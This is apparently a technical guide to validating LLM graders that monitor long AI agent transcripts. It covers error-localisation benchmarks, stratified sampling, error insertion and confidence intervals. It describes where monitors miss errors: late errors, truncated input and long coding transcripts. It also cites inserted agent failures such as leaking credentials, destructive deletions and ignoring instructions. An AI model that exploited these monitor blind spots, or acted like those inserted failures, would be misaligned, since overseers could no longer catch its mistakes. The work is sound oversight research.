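In one example, an AI travel agent treated nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. It later corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget but did not correct the hotel total. A grader that sees the later checks might conclude that the agent had verified the budget.

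With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying LLM, the developers' own method, RCTA, found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for ECHO, the best of five existing methods. RCTA summarises the run in segments, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps. It also retrieves any earlier instructions one agent gave another, so the LLM can decide whether an agent introduced the error or inherited it.

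| Steps in run | Runs | Random guess | Single prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 1.6–10% | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 0.8–1.6% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 0.6–0.8% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.5–0.6% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 0.1–0.5% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

All six methods did worse in each group of longer runs than in the shortest group. Beyond 63 steps, however, RCTA's accuracy does not decline steadily, even though a lucky guess becomes several times less likely. The mix of tasks also changes between groups. RCTA was most accurate on the software-repair runs (38.3%), which are the longest on average, while the single prompt found only 1.6% of root causes there. The LLM's input can evidently matter more than the length of the run.

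The task is also hard for newer models. On a subset of 200 runs, 40 from each source, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of root causes with a single prompt and 30.0% with RCTA.

These low scores aren't evidence about late errors, because the root cause in the software and terminal runs comes on average about a quarter of the way through, with roughly 200 steps after it. A grader may fail on such runs because it can't trace a visible failure back to a much earlier step. An error at step 280 of 300 is a different problem, since the grader has to notice it after a long stretch of sound work and with few consequences that would reveal it.

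### People disagree about the step too

People often disagree about the root cause in these runs. Of 310 pairs of annotators who independently labelled the same run, only 40.3% chose the same step. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raises agreement to 50.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Most disagreements were therefore about which event caused the failure rather than exactly where it began.

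If each annotator is independently right with probability $r$, and two wrong answers seldom coincide, the share of pairs that agree is about $r^2$. An agreement of 40.3% then implies that $r$ is about 63%, so a perfect grader would match a single annotator only about 63% of the time.

The final labels should be better than that. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the developers checked every run again and removed 60 of 1,200. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round of labelling had only one complete annotation, so there was no second independent label to reveal a mistake. To test whether the choice of label affects their ranking of methods, the developers drew labels at random from the annotators' original answers 10,000 times. RCTA came first every time, so the ranking is more secure than the accuracy figures.

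### Errors near the end of long runs

*LongRCA Bench* provides the most direct evidence on late errors in long runs. It further divides the runs from each source by the number of steps after the root cause. The table shows RCTA's exact accuracy for each group, with the range of steps in brackets. The terminal runs are missing because there were too few to divide.

| Source | Fewest steps after | Middle group | Most steps after |
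|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 16.3% (0–16) | 18.8% (17–87) | 21.4% (88–470) |
| Everyday services | 13.2% (0–17) | 48.6% (18–34) | 14.3% (35–97) |
| Web browsing | 46.9% (2–9) | 40.3% (16–33) | 16.7% (34–62) |
| Software repair | 53.5% (13–137) | 31.0% (138–234) | 30.2% (235–605) |

In web browsing, RCTA was much better at finding errors close to the end. In everyday services, it did badly both on errors near the end and on those with the most steps after them. It did best in the middle group, as did all five other methods. In travel planning, which has about 228 runs per group, the first and last groups differ by 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. In software, the group with the fewest steps after the error includes errors with up to 137 steps after them, so it is a poor test of late errors.

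The number of steps after the error is also tied to run length, because a run with 235 steps after its root cause must have at least 236 steps. The decline in accuracy in web browsing might therefore reflect longer runs. Accuracy was more consistently related to the amount of text than to the number of steps after the error. In travel planning and everyday services, all six methods did worse on the third of runs with the most text than on the third with the least. In everyday services, RCTA's accuracy fell from 41.7% on the third with the least text to 11.1% on the third with the most.

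This breakdown includes only failed runs, so it doesn't measure whether a grader would notice a late error without being told that something had gone wrong. Late errors may be harder to catch because they leave fewer wrong steps for a step-by-step grader to flag. At its rate of 42.9%, the Qwen model would miss a single wrong step 57% of the time, but if its misses were independent, it would miss every one of ten wrong steps less than 1% of the time.

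The steps that follow an error aren't independent, though. A grader that accepts a false premise may accept everything built on it, and then an early error is no easier to detect than a late one. Martin and Roger found that classifiers miss dangerous actions more often in longer coding transcripts. This is closer to the question, but the effect of length may not be due to where the actions occur in the transcript.

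Late first errors may also be rare in long failed runs, which would make them hard to study. *TRAJDEBUG* counted an average of 7.6 errors per failed run. If those errors occurred at random points, the first would come about 12% of the way through on average. A random sample of long failures would then contain many late errors, but very few without an earlier mistake that could alert the grader.

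## How should a validation set be divided by length, error position and task type?

A random sample of deployed transcripts makes a poor validation set for rare failures, because it contains few long transcripts and hardly any whose first error comes late. A team can correct this by deciding in advance which cells, or combinations of length, error position and task type, it needs and then deliberately adding transcripts to the rare ones. In the invented example below, a team uses one grader for both a coding agent and a customer-service agent.

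### Measure the length that the grader reads

The team should record both the number of steps in each transcript and the number of tokens that reach the grader. The number of steps determines how often a grader would name the right step by luck. Tokens matter because the grader's input limit is in tokens, and a single tool result can run to thousands of them. If software shortens transcripts before grading, the original token count is misleading. For example, a grader that receives only the first 16,000 tokens gets the same length of input from a 60,000-token transcript as from a 20,000-token one.

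Cutting off the end of a transcript removes late errors first. Trimming every step keeps all the steps but may remove the detail that reveals an error. Shortened transcripts therefore need to be a separate group in the validation set.

The team should use deployed transcripts to set the boundaries between length groups, before it sees any grader results. Otherwise it might pick cut-offs that exaggerate a fall in accuracy or hide one. *LongRCA Bench* divides its 1,140 runs into five groups with an algorithm that uses only their lengths and makes the groups as equal in size as possible. It repeats the analysis with four groups and with six. The paper's own method had the highest accuracy in every group each time, but the small rises and falls between neighbouring groups changed. So a team that sees a dip in one group should try other boundaries before looking for an explanation.

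Dividing transcripts by length into groups of equal size gives little information about accuracy on the longest ones. The longest group in *LongRCA Bench* covers 221 to 728 steps, but 80% of its runs have 400 steps or fewer. If very long runs matter, the team should add a boundary at a higher step count, even if few transcripts exceed it. The team also needs a boundary at the grader's input limit, where accuracy may change abruptly.

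The invented team's grader accepts 200,000 tokens. The rubric and the answer take up 20,000 of them, which leaves 180,000 for the transcript. The team sets boundaries at 10,000, 50,000 and 180,000 tokens for both coding and customer service. Separate boundaries for each task would fill the groups more evenly, but the team couldn't then compare the tasks at equal length.

### Add error position to faulty transcripts only

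Transcripts without errors have no error position, so the team divides them by length and task type alone and calculates a false-positive rate for each combination. It divides transcripts with errors by error position as well and calculates sensitivity for each combination. Neither rate means much without the other, since a grader that flags every long transcript has perfect sensitivity for long transcripts at every error position.

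To test detection, the team should group transcripts by the position of the first error, because any earlier error could lead the grader to flag the run. A run with a harmless error at step 12 and its root cause at step 140 doesn't test whether the grader detects late errors. To test localisation, the team also needs to know which step contains the root cause.

Grouping errors by the third of the transcript they fall in is convenient because a transcript of any length can be divided into thirds. Thirds mean little in an eight-step run, though, so short transcripts can stay undivided. Annotators should also record the exact step of the error and the step that contains the evidence against it, so that the team can later regroup the results by any of the other measures of lateness.

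### Merge cells that answer the same question

Two tasks, four length groups and four conditions (sound, or a first error in the first, middle or last third) make 32 cells, many of which would be almost empty. A combination should have its own cell if a missed error there would have serious consequences, if such transcripts are common, or if there is evidence that graders behave differently on them. The team should never merge sound transcripts with faulty ones, because high accuracy on one can hide low accuracy on the other, or the longest transcripts with the shortest, because the set is meant to compare them.

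The invented team ends up with 15 cells. The shares, also invented, add up to 100% of deployed transcripts.

| Task | Tokens the grader reads | Transcript | Deployed share | How to fill the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Under 10,000 | Sound | 40% | Random sample |
| | | Faulty | 8% | Random sample |
| | 10,000 or more | Sound | 8% | Random sample |
| | | First error in first two thirds | 3% | Oversample |
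| | | First error in last third | 1% | Oversample, insert errors |
| Coding | Under 10,000 | Sound | 8% | Random sample |
| | | Faulty | 2% | Oversample |
| | 10,000 to 50,000 | Sound | 12% | Random sample |
| | | First error in first two thirds | 4.5% | Oversample |
| | | First error in last third | 0.5% | Oversample, insert errors |
| | 50,000 to 180,000 | Sound | 6% | Oversample |
| | | First error in first two thirds | 4.2% | Oversample |
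| | | First error in last third | 0.3% | Oversample, insert errors |
| | Cut at 180,000 | Sound | 1.5% | Oversample |
| | | Faulty | 1% | Oversample |

Customer-service transcripts rarely exceed 50,000 tokens, so the team puts everything above 10,000 in one group. It also groups errors from the first two thirds of a transcript together, because its main question is about late errors. If it also wants the grader to locate root causes, it should keep the first third separate, because the method in *TrajAudit* found far fewer of the earliest errors than of the middle ones. Every transcript keeps its detailed labels, so the team can undo any merge.

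The team can read task type and length from its logs, so it knows exactly how common each combination is, but people must label some transcripts before it can estimate how many are faulty and where the errors lie. It should therefore start with a random sample, which gives a first estimate of both and an unbiased check of overall accuracy. But a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about three long coding transcripts with a late first error.

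### Oversample natural cases, then reweight

Oversampling means drawing more transcripts from a rare group than its share of deployment would give. The errors are real, and only the mix is artificial. To estimate accuracy in deployment, the team uses the same weighted sum as before, but with deployed shares as the weights:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_c W_c\,\hat{a}_c$$

Here $W_c$ is the deployed share of cell $c$, and $\hat{a}_c$ is the grader's measured accuracy in that cell. To calculate sensitivity, the team sums over only the faulty cells and divides the result by those cells' combined share.

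Without this correction, some measures can be badly wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested graders on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk, 300 of them faulty. One grader flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the sound ones, so about 85% of the runs it flagged were faulty. If only 5% of real traffic were faulty and the grader flagged runs at the same two rates, just 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

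*LongRCA Bench* offers a check on reweighting because it reports results for both the full benchmark of 1,140 runs and a sample of 200, with 40 from each of the five sources. Its method found the root-cause step in 27.0% of the sampled runs. Weighting each source by its share of the full benchmark lowered this to 24.7%, close to the 24.1% found on the full benchmark.

Reweighting worked less well for a method that repeatedly halves the transcript to search for the error. The reweighted estimate of its accuracy was 7.7%, but its accuracy on the full benchmark was 3.4%. Travel planning makes up 60% of the benchmark, so its 40 sampled runs carried 60% of the weight. The method got 3 of them right, compared with about one expected from its full-benchmark accuracy. Equal quotas are useful for comparing cells, but they make the overall estimate less precise. The 200 equally divided runs estimate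 overall accuracy about as precisely as 98 runs drawn at random would, if accuracy varies about as much within each source.

The team can oversample long transcripts, but it can't pick out transcripts with late errors until someone has labelled them. It can look for clues, such as a failed final test or a later customer complaint. It then has to record each transcript's chance of selection and weight the transcript by one divided by that chance. If the team labels every transcript that led to a complaint and one in 20 of the others, each labelled transcript without a complaint counts 20 times. Every transcript must have some chance of selection, because a team that labelled only the transcripts its grader had flagged would never find an error the grader had missed.

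### Insert a known error into a real transcript

Oversampling can fail when natural cases are extremely rare. The team can then insert an error into a correct transcript, choosing the kind of error and the step where it occurs.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built a large set of this kind. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 LLM graders on 2,904 coding transcripts. The original sessions came from an internal collection and a public dataset, SWE-chat. The procedure had four stages:

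1. An LLM edited a real session to insert one failure of a chosen kind and an intended severity from 1 to 10. The kinds were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, destructive deletions, ignored instructions and broader safety or security problems.
2. A filter removed implausible results. Sometimes, for example, the editing model had written a tool result without the tool call that should have produced it.
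3. Several other models, which knew what the editor had inserted, reviewed each transcript and settled on a reference severity.
4. The graders read the full transcript and a rubric for one kind of failure. They didn't know what the editor had inserted, where it was or how severe it was meant to be.

The third stage was necessary because the edit didn't always have the intended severity. Any team that inserts errors should likewise label the finished transcript rather than rely on the instruction it gave the editor. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8, but the graders' scores ranged from 2 to 7. A team that inserts an error can know that it is there and where it is, but people can still disagree about how serious it is.

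LLMs also produced the reference scores, so a grader does well by agreeing with other LLMs. Apollo Research acknowledges this circularity. Its staff reviewed 100 cases by hand and agreed with the reference scores in 99. But they had adjusted the pipeline until it reached that rate, so the figure may overstate how accurate the reference scores are.

The rarest cells are also hard to fill, even artificially. Only 45 of the set's 2,904 transcripts had a severity of 10, because a catastrophe is difficult to insert plausibly. The pooled results also hid differences between kinds of failure. Apollo Research measured how well each grader ranked transcripts by severity, using a correlation for which 1 is a perfect ranking. A single grader's correlation could differ by about 0.15 between kinds of failure. Most graders did worst on ignored instructions, and nearly all did better on deletions. Apollo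 Research doesn't break the results down by transcript length or error position, but a team that records the step of each edit could do so with the same method.

### Grade the original as well

The grader should judge each transcript both with and without the inserted error, because it may flag the faulty copy for reasons unrelated to the error.

In Mohammadi's experiment, one grader was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty copies, although it couldn't have detected these faults because they didn't change the reply. It flagged the sound originals just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty copies minus the flag rate on their originals. This difference was zero for these four kinds of fault. When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged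 all of these faulty copies and none of the 100 sound runs. The sound runs have only six steps, so this result isn't evidence about long transcripts.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found the same effect in medical agents. The study created 416 faulty runs by inserting errors into verified ones. When an error left the final answer unchanged, graders that saw only that answer couldn't distinguish the faulty run from a correct one, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs.

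Truncation can have the same result. If an error in a coding transcript comes after the 180,000-token limit and nothing before the cut reveals it, the grader receives the same text as it would if the error were absent. Its sensitivity to such errors therefore equals its false-positive rate. A team can predict this without labelling more transcripts, and fixing it requires changing what the grader receives.

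### Place the same error at several depths

A team can test the effect of an error's position by inserting the same error at several points in a transcript. Suppose it takes 50 long, error-free coding transcripts and makes three copies of each. The agent prints a password to a log file 10% of the way through the first copy, 50% through the second and 90% through the third. The task, length and kind of error stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in how the grader scores the copies.

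The error has to be plausible at every depth. An agent could print a password at almost any point, but it can't misreport a test result before it has run a test. The distance between the error and the evidence should stay constant, unless the team wants to study it. Someone also has to check that each copy contains only the intended error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) did this by hand.

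The 150 faulty copies are made from 50 originals, and a grader that misreads one original may misread all three of its copies, so the sample size for general conclusions is closer to 50. If the team uses part of the set to improve its rubric and the rest for testing, all the copies of one original belong in the same part. *ReCast* (2026), a method for locating errors, similarly keeps all runs of the same task together when it separates training data from test data.

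Another approach is to insert errors at many places and then select by position. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) did this with teams of agents that solve mathematics problems. The researchers generated 1,200 failed runs for each of four combinations of dataset and team, then drew subsets in which most errors fell in the first, middle or last third. This allows more varied errors, but the groups may differ in more than error position.

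The way errors are inserted can also make them easier to detect at some positions than at others. If an LLM changes only the text of step 15 in a 150-step transcript, the 135 later steps still describe a run in which the error never happened. An edit at step 135 leaves only 15 such steps. A grader might therefore catch more early errors because more of the transcript contradicts them. To avoid this, a team can restore the agent's environment at the chosen step, insert the error and let the agent continue. But the agent may then repair the error or make new ones, so someone must check the new steps too.

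### Pad a short transcript

A team can test the effect of length by padding a short transcript whose label it already knows with extra text, keeping the task, the error and the evidence the same. Tang and colleagues built their long training examples for graders in a similar way.

For agent transcripts, padding can also separate the effects of the steps before an error from those of the steps after it, which moving an error within one transcript can't do. Suppose a 20-step run has an error at step 10, and the team makes two longer copies:

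| Version | Total steps | Steps before the error | Steps after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 sound steps added at the start | 120 | 109 | 10 |
| 100 sound steps added at the end | 120 | 9 | 110 |

The second version differs from the original only in having more steps before the error, and the third only in having more steps after it. The two long versions are the same length but differ in where the error occurs.

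The padding should resemble work the agent might do. In a coding transcript, it could be another finished task from the same project, as if the user had made two requests in one session. But this padding would lack the failed attempts and repaired mistakes of a naturally long run. Chroma found that text on the same topic distracts models more than unrelated text does, so a padded transcript is probably easier to grade than a natural one of the same length.

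| Method | What it controls | What becomes unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling natural cases | The number of transcripts in each known group | The mix of transcripts, until the team reweights it |
| Inserting one error | The kind of error and its step | The variety of errors, and sometimes the steps that follow |
| Same error at several depths | Task, length and kind of error | How often that error occurs at each depth |
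| Padding a short transcript | Task, error and evidence | The extra steps, which have no bearing on the error |

### A large synthetic set can still lack long runs

Automated insertion can produce far more transcripts than people could label. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks. The developers made each one by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injecting a failure. According to *ReCast*, they kept only the injections that turned a success into a failure. The set covers 18 kinds of error and 15 systems for running agents.

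*LongRCA Bench* reports that people reviewed only 100 of the runs, or 0.8%. Even if all 100 had been correct, as many as 3% of the labels in the full set, or about 370, could still be wrong. The procedure gives some protection against wrong labels, because the developers know where they inserted each error and saw the run fail afterwards. But an agent that often fails might have failed on the second attempt even without the inserted error. If it fails 30% of the time from a given step, a harmless edit there would appear to cause a failure 30% of the time. A team that copies this method should therefore rerun some transcripts from the same step without the edit.

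Size also doesn't compensate for missing cells. The runs in *Who&When Pro* average 7.5 steps, for a total of about 92,000. *LongRCA Bench* has fewer than a tenth as many runs but 178,137 steps, although the two may count steps differently. *Who&When Pro* contains no successful runs, so a developer can't use it to measure a false-positive rate. It also contains no errors that left the outcome intact, such as a correct refund issued without the required check. The clinical study found that its benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A developer who kept only errors that changed the outcome could miss that kind of failure.

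### Are inserted errors easier or odder than natural ones?

If inserted errors look artificial, a grader may catch them but miss real ones. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) tested whether people could tell the difference. Each successful run was matched with a similar failed run in which people had labelled the error, and an LLM adapted that error to the successful run. Four experts spent more than 120 hours in total reviewing an equal mix of inserted and natural errors, without knowing which were which.

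The experts mistook 47.1% of the inserted errors for natural ones and recognised only 42.3% of the natural errors as natural, so they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that inserted errors can look realistic individually when they are modelled on real errors.

But a set of realistic errors can still be too narrow. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 LLM-written programs for the work of human students, and rated the LLM's errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78). Yet 68% of the LLM's errors were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, such as a loop that runs once too often. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the study's named categories. Filtering for realism may narrow the set further if the filter favours tidy, recognisable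 mistakes.

Inserted errors can also contain clues that a real run wouldn't have. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the system refunded the wrong amount but the reply still stated the right one. When Mohammadi let a real agent handle refunds, all 20 of its replies stated the amount it had refunded. A grader could therefore catch the inserted errors by checking whether the reply contradicted the steps, which never happened in this agent's runs.

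Published benchmark results are consistent with inserted errors being easier to locate than natural ones. With the same LLM, the DeFA method was much more accurate on its *Who&When Pro* runs than on the natural failures in Who&When. But the *Who&When Pro* runs are also much shorter, which could explain the difference instead.

A team can measure how much easier inserted errors are to catch than natural ones by including at least some natural errors in every cell that contains inserted ones and comparing the grader's sensitivity to each. If the grader catches 90% of the inserted errors but 60% of similar natural ones, results on the inserted set overstate its ability. The inserted errors could still show whether sensitivity changes with depth, provided the edits are consistent enough to be equally artificial at each depth. In any case, the team should leave them out of the reweighted estimate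 of deployed accuracy, which is about natural errors.

A team can also check whether the inserted errors are as varied as natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 solutions in which a model had made its own calculation errors, then counted how many of those errors the paper's error generator reproduced. The generator eventually reproduced nearly all of them. Errors in agent transcripts are too varied for exact matches, but a team can compare how often each kind of error occurs in the natural and inserted sets.

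### Label long transcripts twice

Two people should independently label every transcript in the long cells, without seeing the grader's verdict. A typical transcript in *LongRCA Bench* took 30 to 40 minutes to label, so having two people label 100 long transcripts would take 100 to 133 hours in total. For short transcripts, a second label on a sample may be enough.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who sorted failures on a software-engineering benchmark into broad categories reached a kappa of 0.929. Agreement was much lower in *LongRCA Bench*, where annotators had to identify the exact root-cause step. Two annotators who blamed the same agent usually chose the same step, but their choices were typically 42 steps apart when they blamed different agents.

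A team should ask annotators separate questions, from easiest to hardest: whether the transcript contains an error, what kind it is, where the first error occurs, and which step is the root cause. Annotators who disagree about the exact step may still agree that the error falls in the last third of the transcript, which is enough to assign the transcript to a cell.

A trial round helps find gaps in the instructions. In *LongRCA Bench*, exact agreement on the step rose from 24.7% in a trial with 100 transcripts to 40.3% in the main round. The transcripts were different, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. The developers also gave annotators LLM-written summaries to help them navigate long runs, but told the LLM not to suggest a cause.

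When two annotators disagree, a third person should decide after reading the transcript and both written explanations. Annotators should check transcripts with inserted errors in the same way, since the original transcript may already have contained an error nobody noticed.

Some cases will remain unclear, for example because an instruction has two reasonable readings. *LongRCA Bench* excludes such transcripts. But unclear cases may be most common in the long cells, and removing them would make those cells look easier than they are. It is better to label them "undecidable" and report their number in each cell.

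The team can then calculate a range for the grader's accuracy. Suppose a cell has 100 transcripts, of which 12 are undecidable, and the grader is right about 66 of the other 88, or 75%. Its accuracy on the whole cell would be 66% if it were wrong about all 12 undecidable transcripts and 78% if it were right about all of them.

The team also needs to count invalid grader output separately, such as a missing verdict or a step number that doesn't exist. Better checks can reduce invalid output without improving judgement much. In *LongRCA Bench*, checking the grader's answers and asking again when they were invalid raised the share of valid answers from 89% to 97%, but changed whether the root-cause step was right in only 3 of 200 transcripts.

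For each cell, the team should report how many verdicts were right, wrong and invalid. When it calculates sensitivity, it should treat invalid verdicts the way the deployed system does. If that system accepts transcripts that receive invalid verdicts, an invalid verdict on a faulty transcript counts as a missed error.

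## How many labelled transcripts does each slice need?

The number of labelled transcripts a slice needs depends on what the team wants to claim about it. About 40 faulty transcripts are enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 points. To claim with 95% confidence that the grader misses fewer than 5% of errors, the team needs at least 59 faulty transcripts, and the grader has to catch the error in every one.

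### Confidence intervals

In the example with 1,000 transcripts, the grader caught 6 of the 30 late errors in long transcripts, or 20%. In a different sample of 30, it might have caught 3 or 10. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

Researchers often leave such intervals out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with LLM graders typically give a single figure. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched informally for psychology articles that used LLMs and reported measures such as precision and recall. Fewer than half of those articles quantified uncertainty in any way.

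The textbook 95% interval is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of items. It works poorly in small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval shrinks to a single point if a grader gets every item right. In their simulations with 100 items, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In Anglin's simulations with high rates and fewer than 50 items, the figure was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

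Both papers recommend the Wilson interval as one of the better choices. It contains every possible true rate $p$ for which the measured rate would be within $z$ standard errors of $p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat{p}$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{n\hat{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n+z^2}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. With $n$ = 30 and $\hat{p}$ = 0.2, the interval is 0.234 ± 0.139, or 9.5% to 37%. (The textbook formula gives 6% to 34%.) Even at the top of this range, the grader misses more than 60% of late errors, so 30 labels are enough to detect a failure this severe. They are probably too few to show whether a new prompt has raised sensitivity from 20% to 35%.

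Precision improves only with the square root of the number of labels. With 150 items per group, the size of the length groups in the first *LongRM* experiment, the margin is about ±8 points at 50% accuracy, and the margin on the difference between two such groups is about ±11. Getting from ±8 to ±4 takes 600 items. Margins are narrower when the true rate is further from 50%. Anglin calculated how many items give a chosen margin, using the Agresti-Coull interval, a close relative of Wilson's:

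| True sensitivity | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

For sensitivity, only faulty transcripts count towards these numbers. If a quarter of the transcripts in a random sample are faulty, the team has to label about 580 to get 145 faulty ones.

All these formulas assume that the transcripts are independent, but copies of one original are related, as are repeated runs of one task. To account for this, Anglin divides the number of items by the "design effect", $1 + \rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. For the 150 faulty copies made from 50 originals, $B$ is 3. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the copies are worth 75 independent transcripts. If the grader always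 does equally well on all copies of an original, $\rho$ is 1 and the copies are worth 50. With few clusters, the interval needs a further correction. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for clusters gave unreliable intervals in small samples.

### The zero-miss rule

Suppose the grader misses a share $m$ of the errors in a cell, and the team draws $n$ faulty transcripts from that cell at random. The chance that the grader catches all of them is $(1-m)^n$. With $m$ = 5% and $n$ = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. A grader that misses 5% or more would therefore pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so a team whose grader catches all 59 can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. In general,

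$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

A claim of fewer than 10% missed takes 29 faulty transcripts, and a claim of fewer than 1% takes 299.

Finding them by random sampling requires a lot of labelling. If long transcripts with late errors make up 3% of traffic, the team would have to label about 59 / 0.03 = 1,970 transcripts to find 59 on average, and about 2,400 to be 95% sure of finding at least 59. For the cell that made up 0.3% of deployed transcripts in the invented team's plan, the team would have to label about 19,700 to find 59 on average.

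Many good graders would also fail under this rule. A grader that misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching all 59. The team can allow for some misses by labelling more transcripts. One miss in 93 supports the same claim, and so do two in 124. With 124 transcripts and up to two misses allowed, the same grader would pass about 55% of the time. But the team has to fix the number of transcripts before it sees the verdicts. If it keeps adding labels until the result is good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

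*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* used a test of this kind with pairs of identical answers, where any preference is a mistake. Two models each judged 102 pairs under each of two rubrics, and to pass, the upper bound on the rate of false preferences had to stay within 5%. Three of the four combinations made no mistakes, which gives an upper bound of 2.9%. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral rubric, made two. Its measured rate was 2%, but its upper bound was 6.0%, so it didn't pass. The paper calls this result "not certified" and stresses that it doesn't prove a defect.

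### Dividing a fixed budget

A team that can afford 400 labels has to decide how many each cell gets. The classical answer is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies to the evaluation of models on a labelling budget. It minimises the error of the overall estimate by giving each cell a number of labels proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

$$n_c = n\,\frac{W_c\,\sigma_c}{\sum_j W_j\,\sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{a_c(1-a_c)}$$

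As before, $W_c$ is the cell's share of deployed transcripts and $a_c$ is the grader's accuracy there. Large cells get more labels because they affect overall accuracy more, and so do cells where the grader is right about half the time, because their results vary most.

The table compares this method with four others for the four cells of the 1,000-transcript example. The second-to-last column gives the Wilson interval for the late-error cell, assuming the grader catches 20% of the errors there. The last column gives the margin on overall accuracy after reweighting.

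| Allocation | Short, sound | Short, faulty | Long, sound | Long, late error | Late-error interval | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 240 | 120 | 28 | 12 | 6–48% | ±2.0 |
| Neyman | 175 | 170 | 30 | 25 | 9–39% | ±1.9 |
| Neyman, at least 59 late errors | 160 | 154 | 27 | 59 | 12–32% | ±1.9 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13–29% | ±2.3 |
| By cost of a mistake | 112 | 109 | 19 | 160 | 15–27% | ±2.3 |

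Neyman allocation gives the late-error cell 25 labels, twice as many as proportional sampling does. That is still too few for a useful estimate, and the zero-miss rule requires even more. The method gives the cell little weight because it holds only 3% of the transcripts.

Equal allocation quadruples that number and widens the overall margin by less than half a point. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also found, on a question-answering benchmark, that equal allocation does little harm to the overall estimate. With the questions divided into five groups, the squared error as a share of that from simple random sampling was 90.9% for equal allocation, 91.4% for proportional allocation and 83.7% for an approximate Neyman allocation.

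The last row assumes that a missed late error is ten times as serious as any other mistake. To estimate the total severity of the grader's mistakes as precisely as possible, the team multiplies each cell's weight by the severity of a mistake there, then applies the Neyman formula. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) likewise chooses labels to suit a decision instead of minimising variance, and shows that Neyman allocation can neglect the prompts that limit the decision most. But the team has to judge how serious each mistake is, and in this example the method leaves only 19 labels to measure false positives on long transcripts. Setting a minimum number of labels for each important cell is simpler, and reserving 59 for late errors barely changes the overall margin.

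Neyman allocation has a worse problem when the failure is hidden, because the formula uses the accuracy that the team is trying to measure. It assigns fewer labels to a cell when the team expects the grader to be more accurate there. If the team wrongly assumes that the grader is 98% accurate on late errors, that cell gets 9 labels instead of 25.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show how this happens with real data. They sorted 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems into ten groups by an automatic score. They then simulated collecting 250 human labels per system, with more labels for the groups that the scores predicted would vary most. Compared with proportional sampling, this lowered the squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. In that system's top group, the scores rated the answers as almost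 certain to be supported by the evidence, so the method cut the group's labels from 25 to 5. Human raters found support for only 77% of the group's answers.

Making the scorer more confident raised the error in 26 of 27 combinations of data and scorer. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within the score groups. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) similarly warns that Neyman allocation can produce much higher variance than proportional allocation.

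A team can instead label a small pilot sample and set the quotas from the results. When Liu and colleagues moderated the quotas, this approach helped on most of the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time. A pilot may also contain too few errors from a rare cell to reveal a problem.

### Some cells will look bad by chance

Suppose a grader is 90% accurate in each of 20 cells, and the team labels 30 transcripts per cell. Each cell has a 7% chance of scoring 80% or lower, so there is a 78% chance that at least one of them will. A team that looks only at its worst cell will often mistake sampling noise for a failure.

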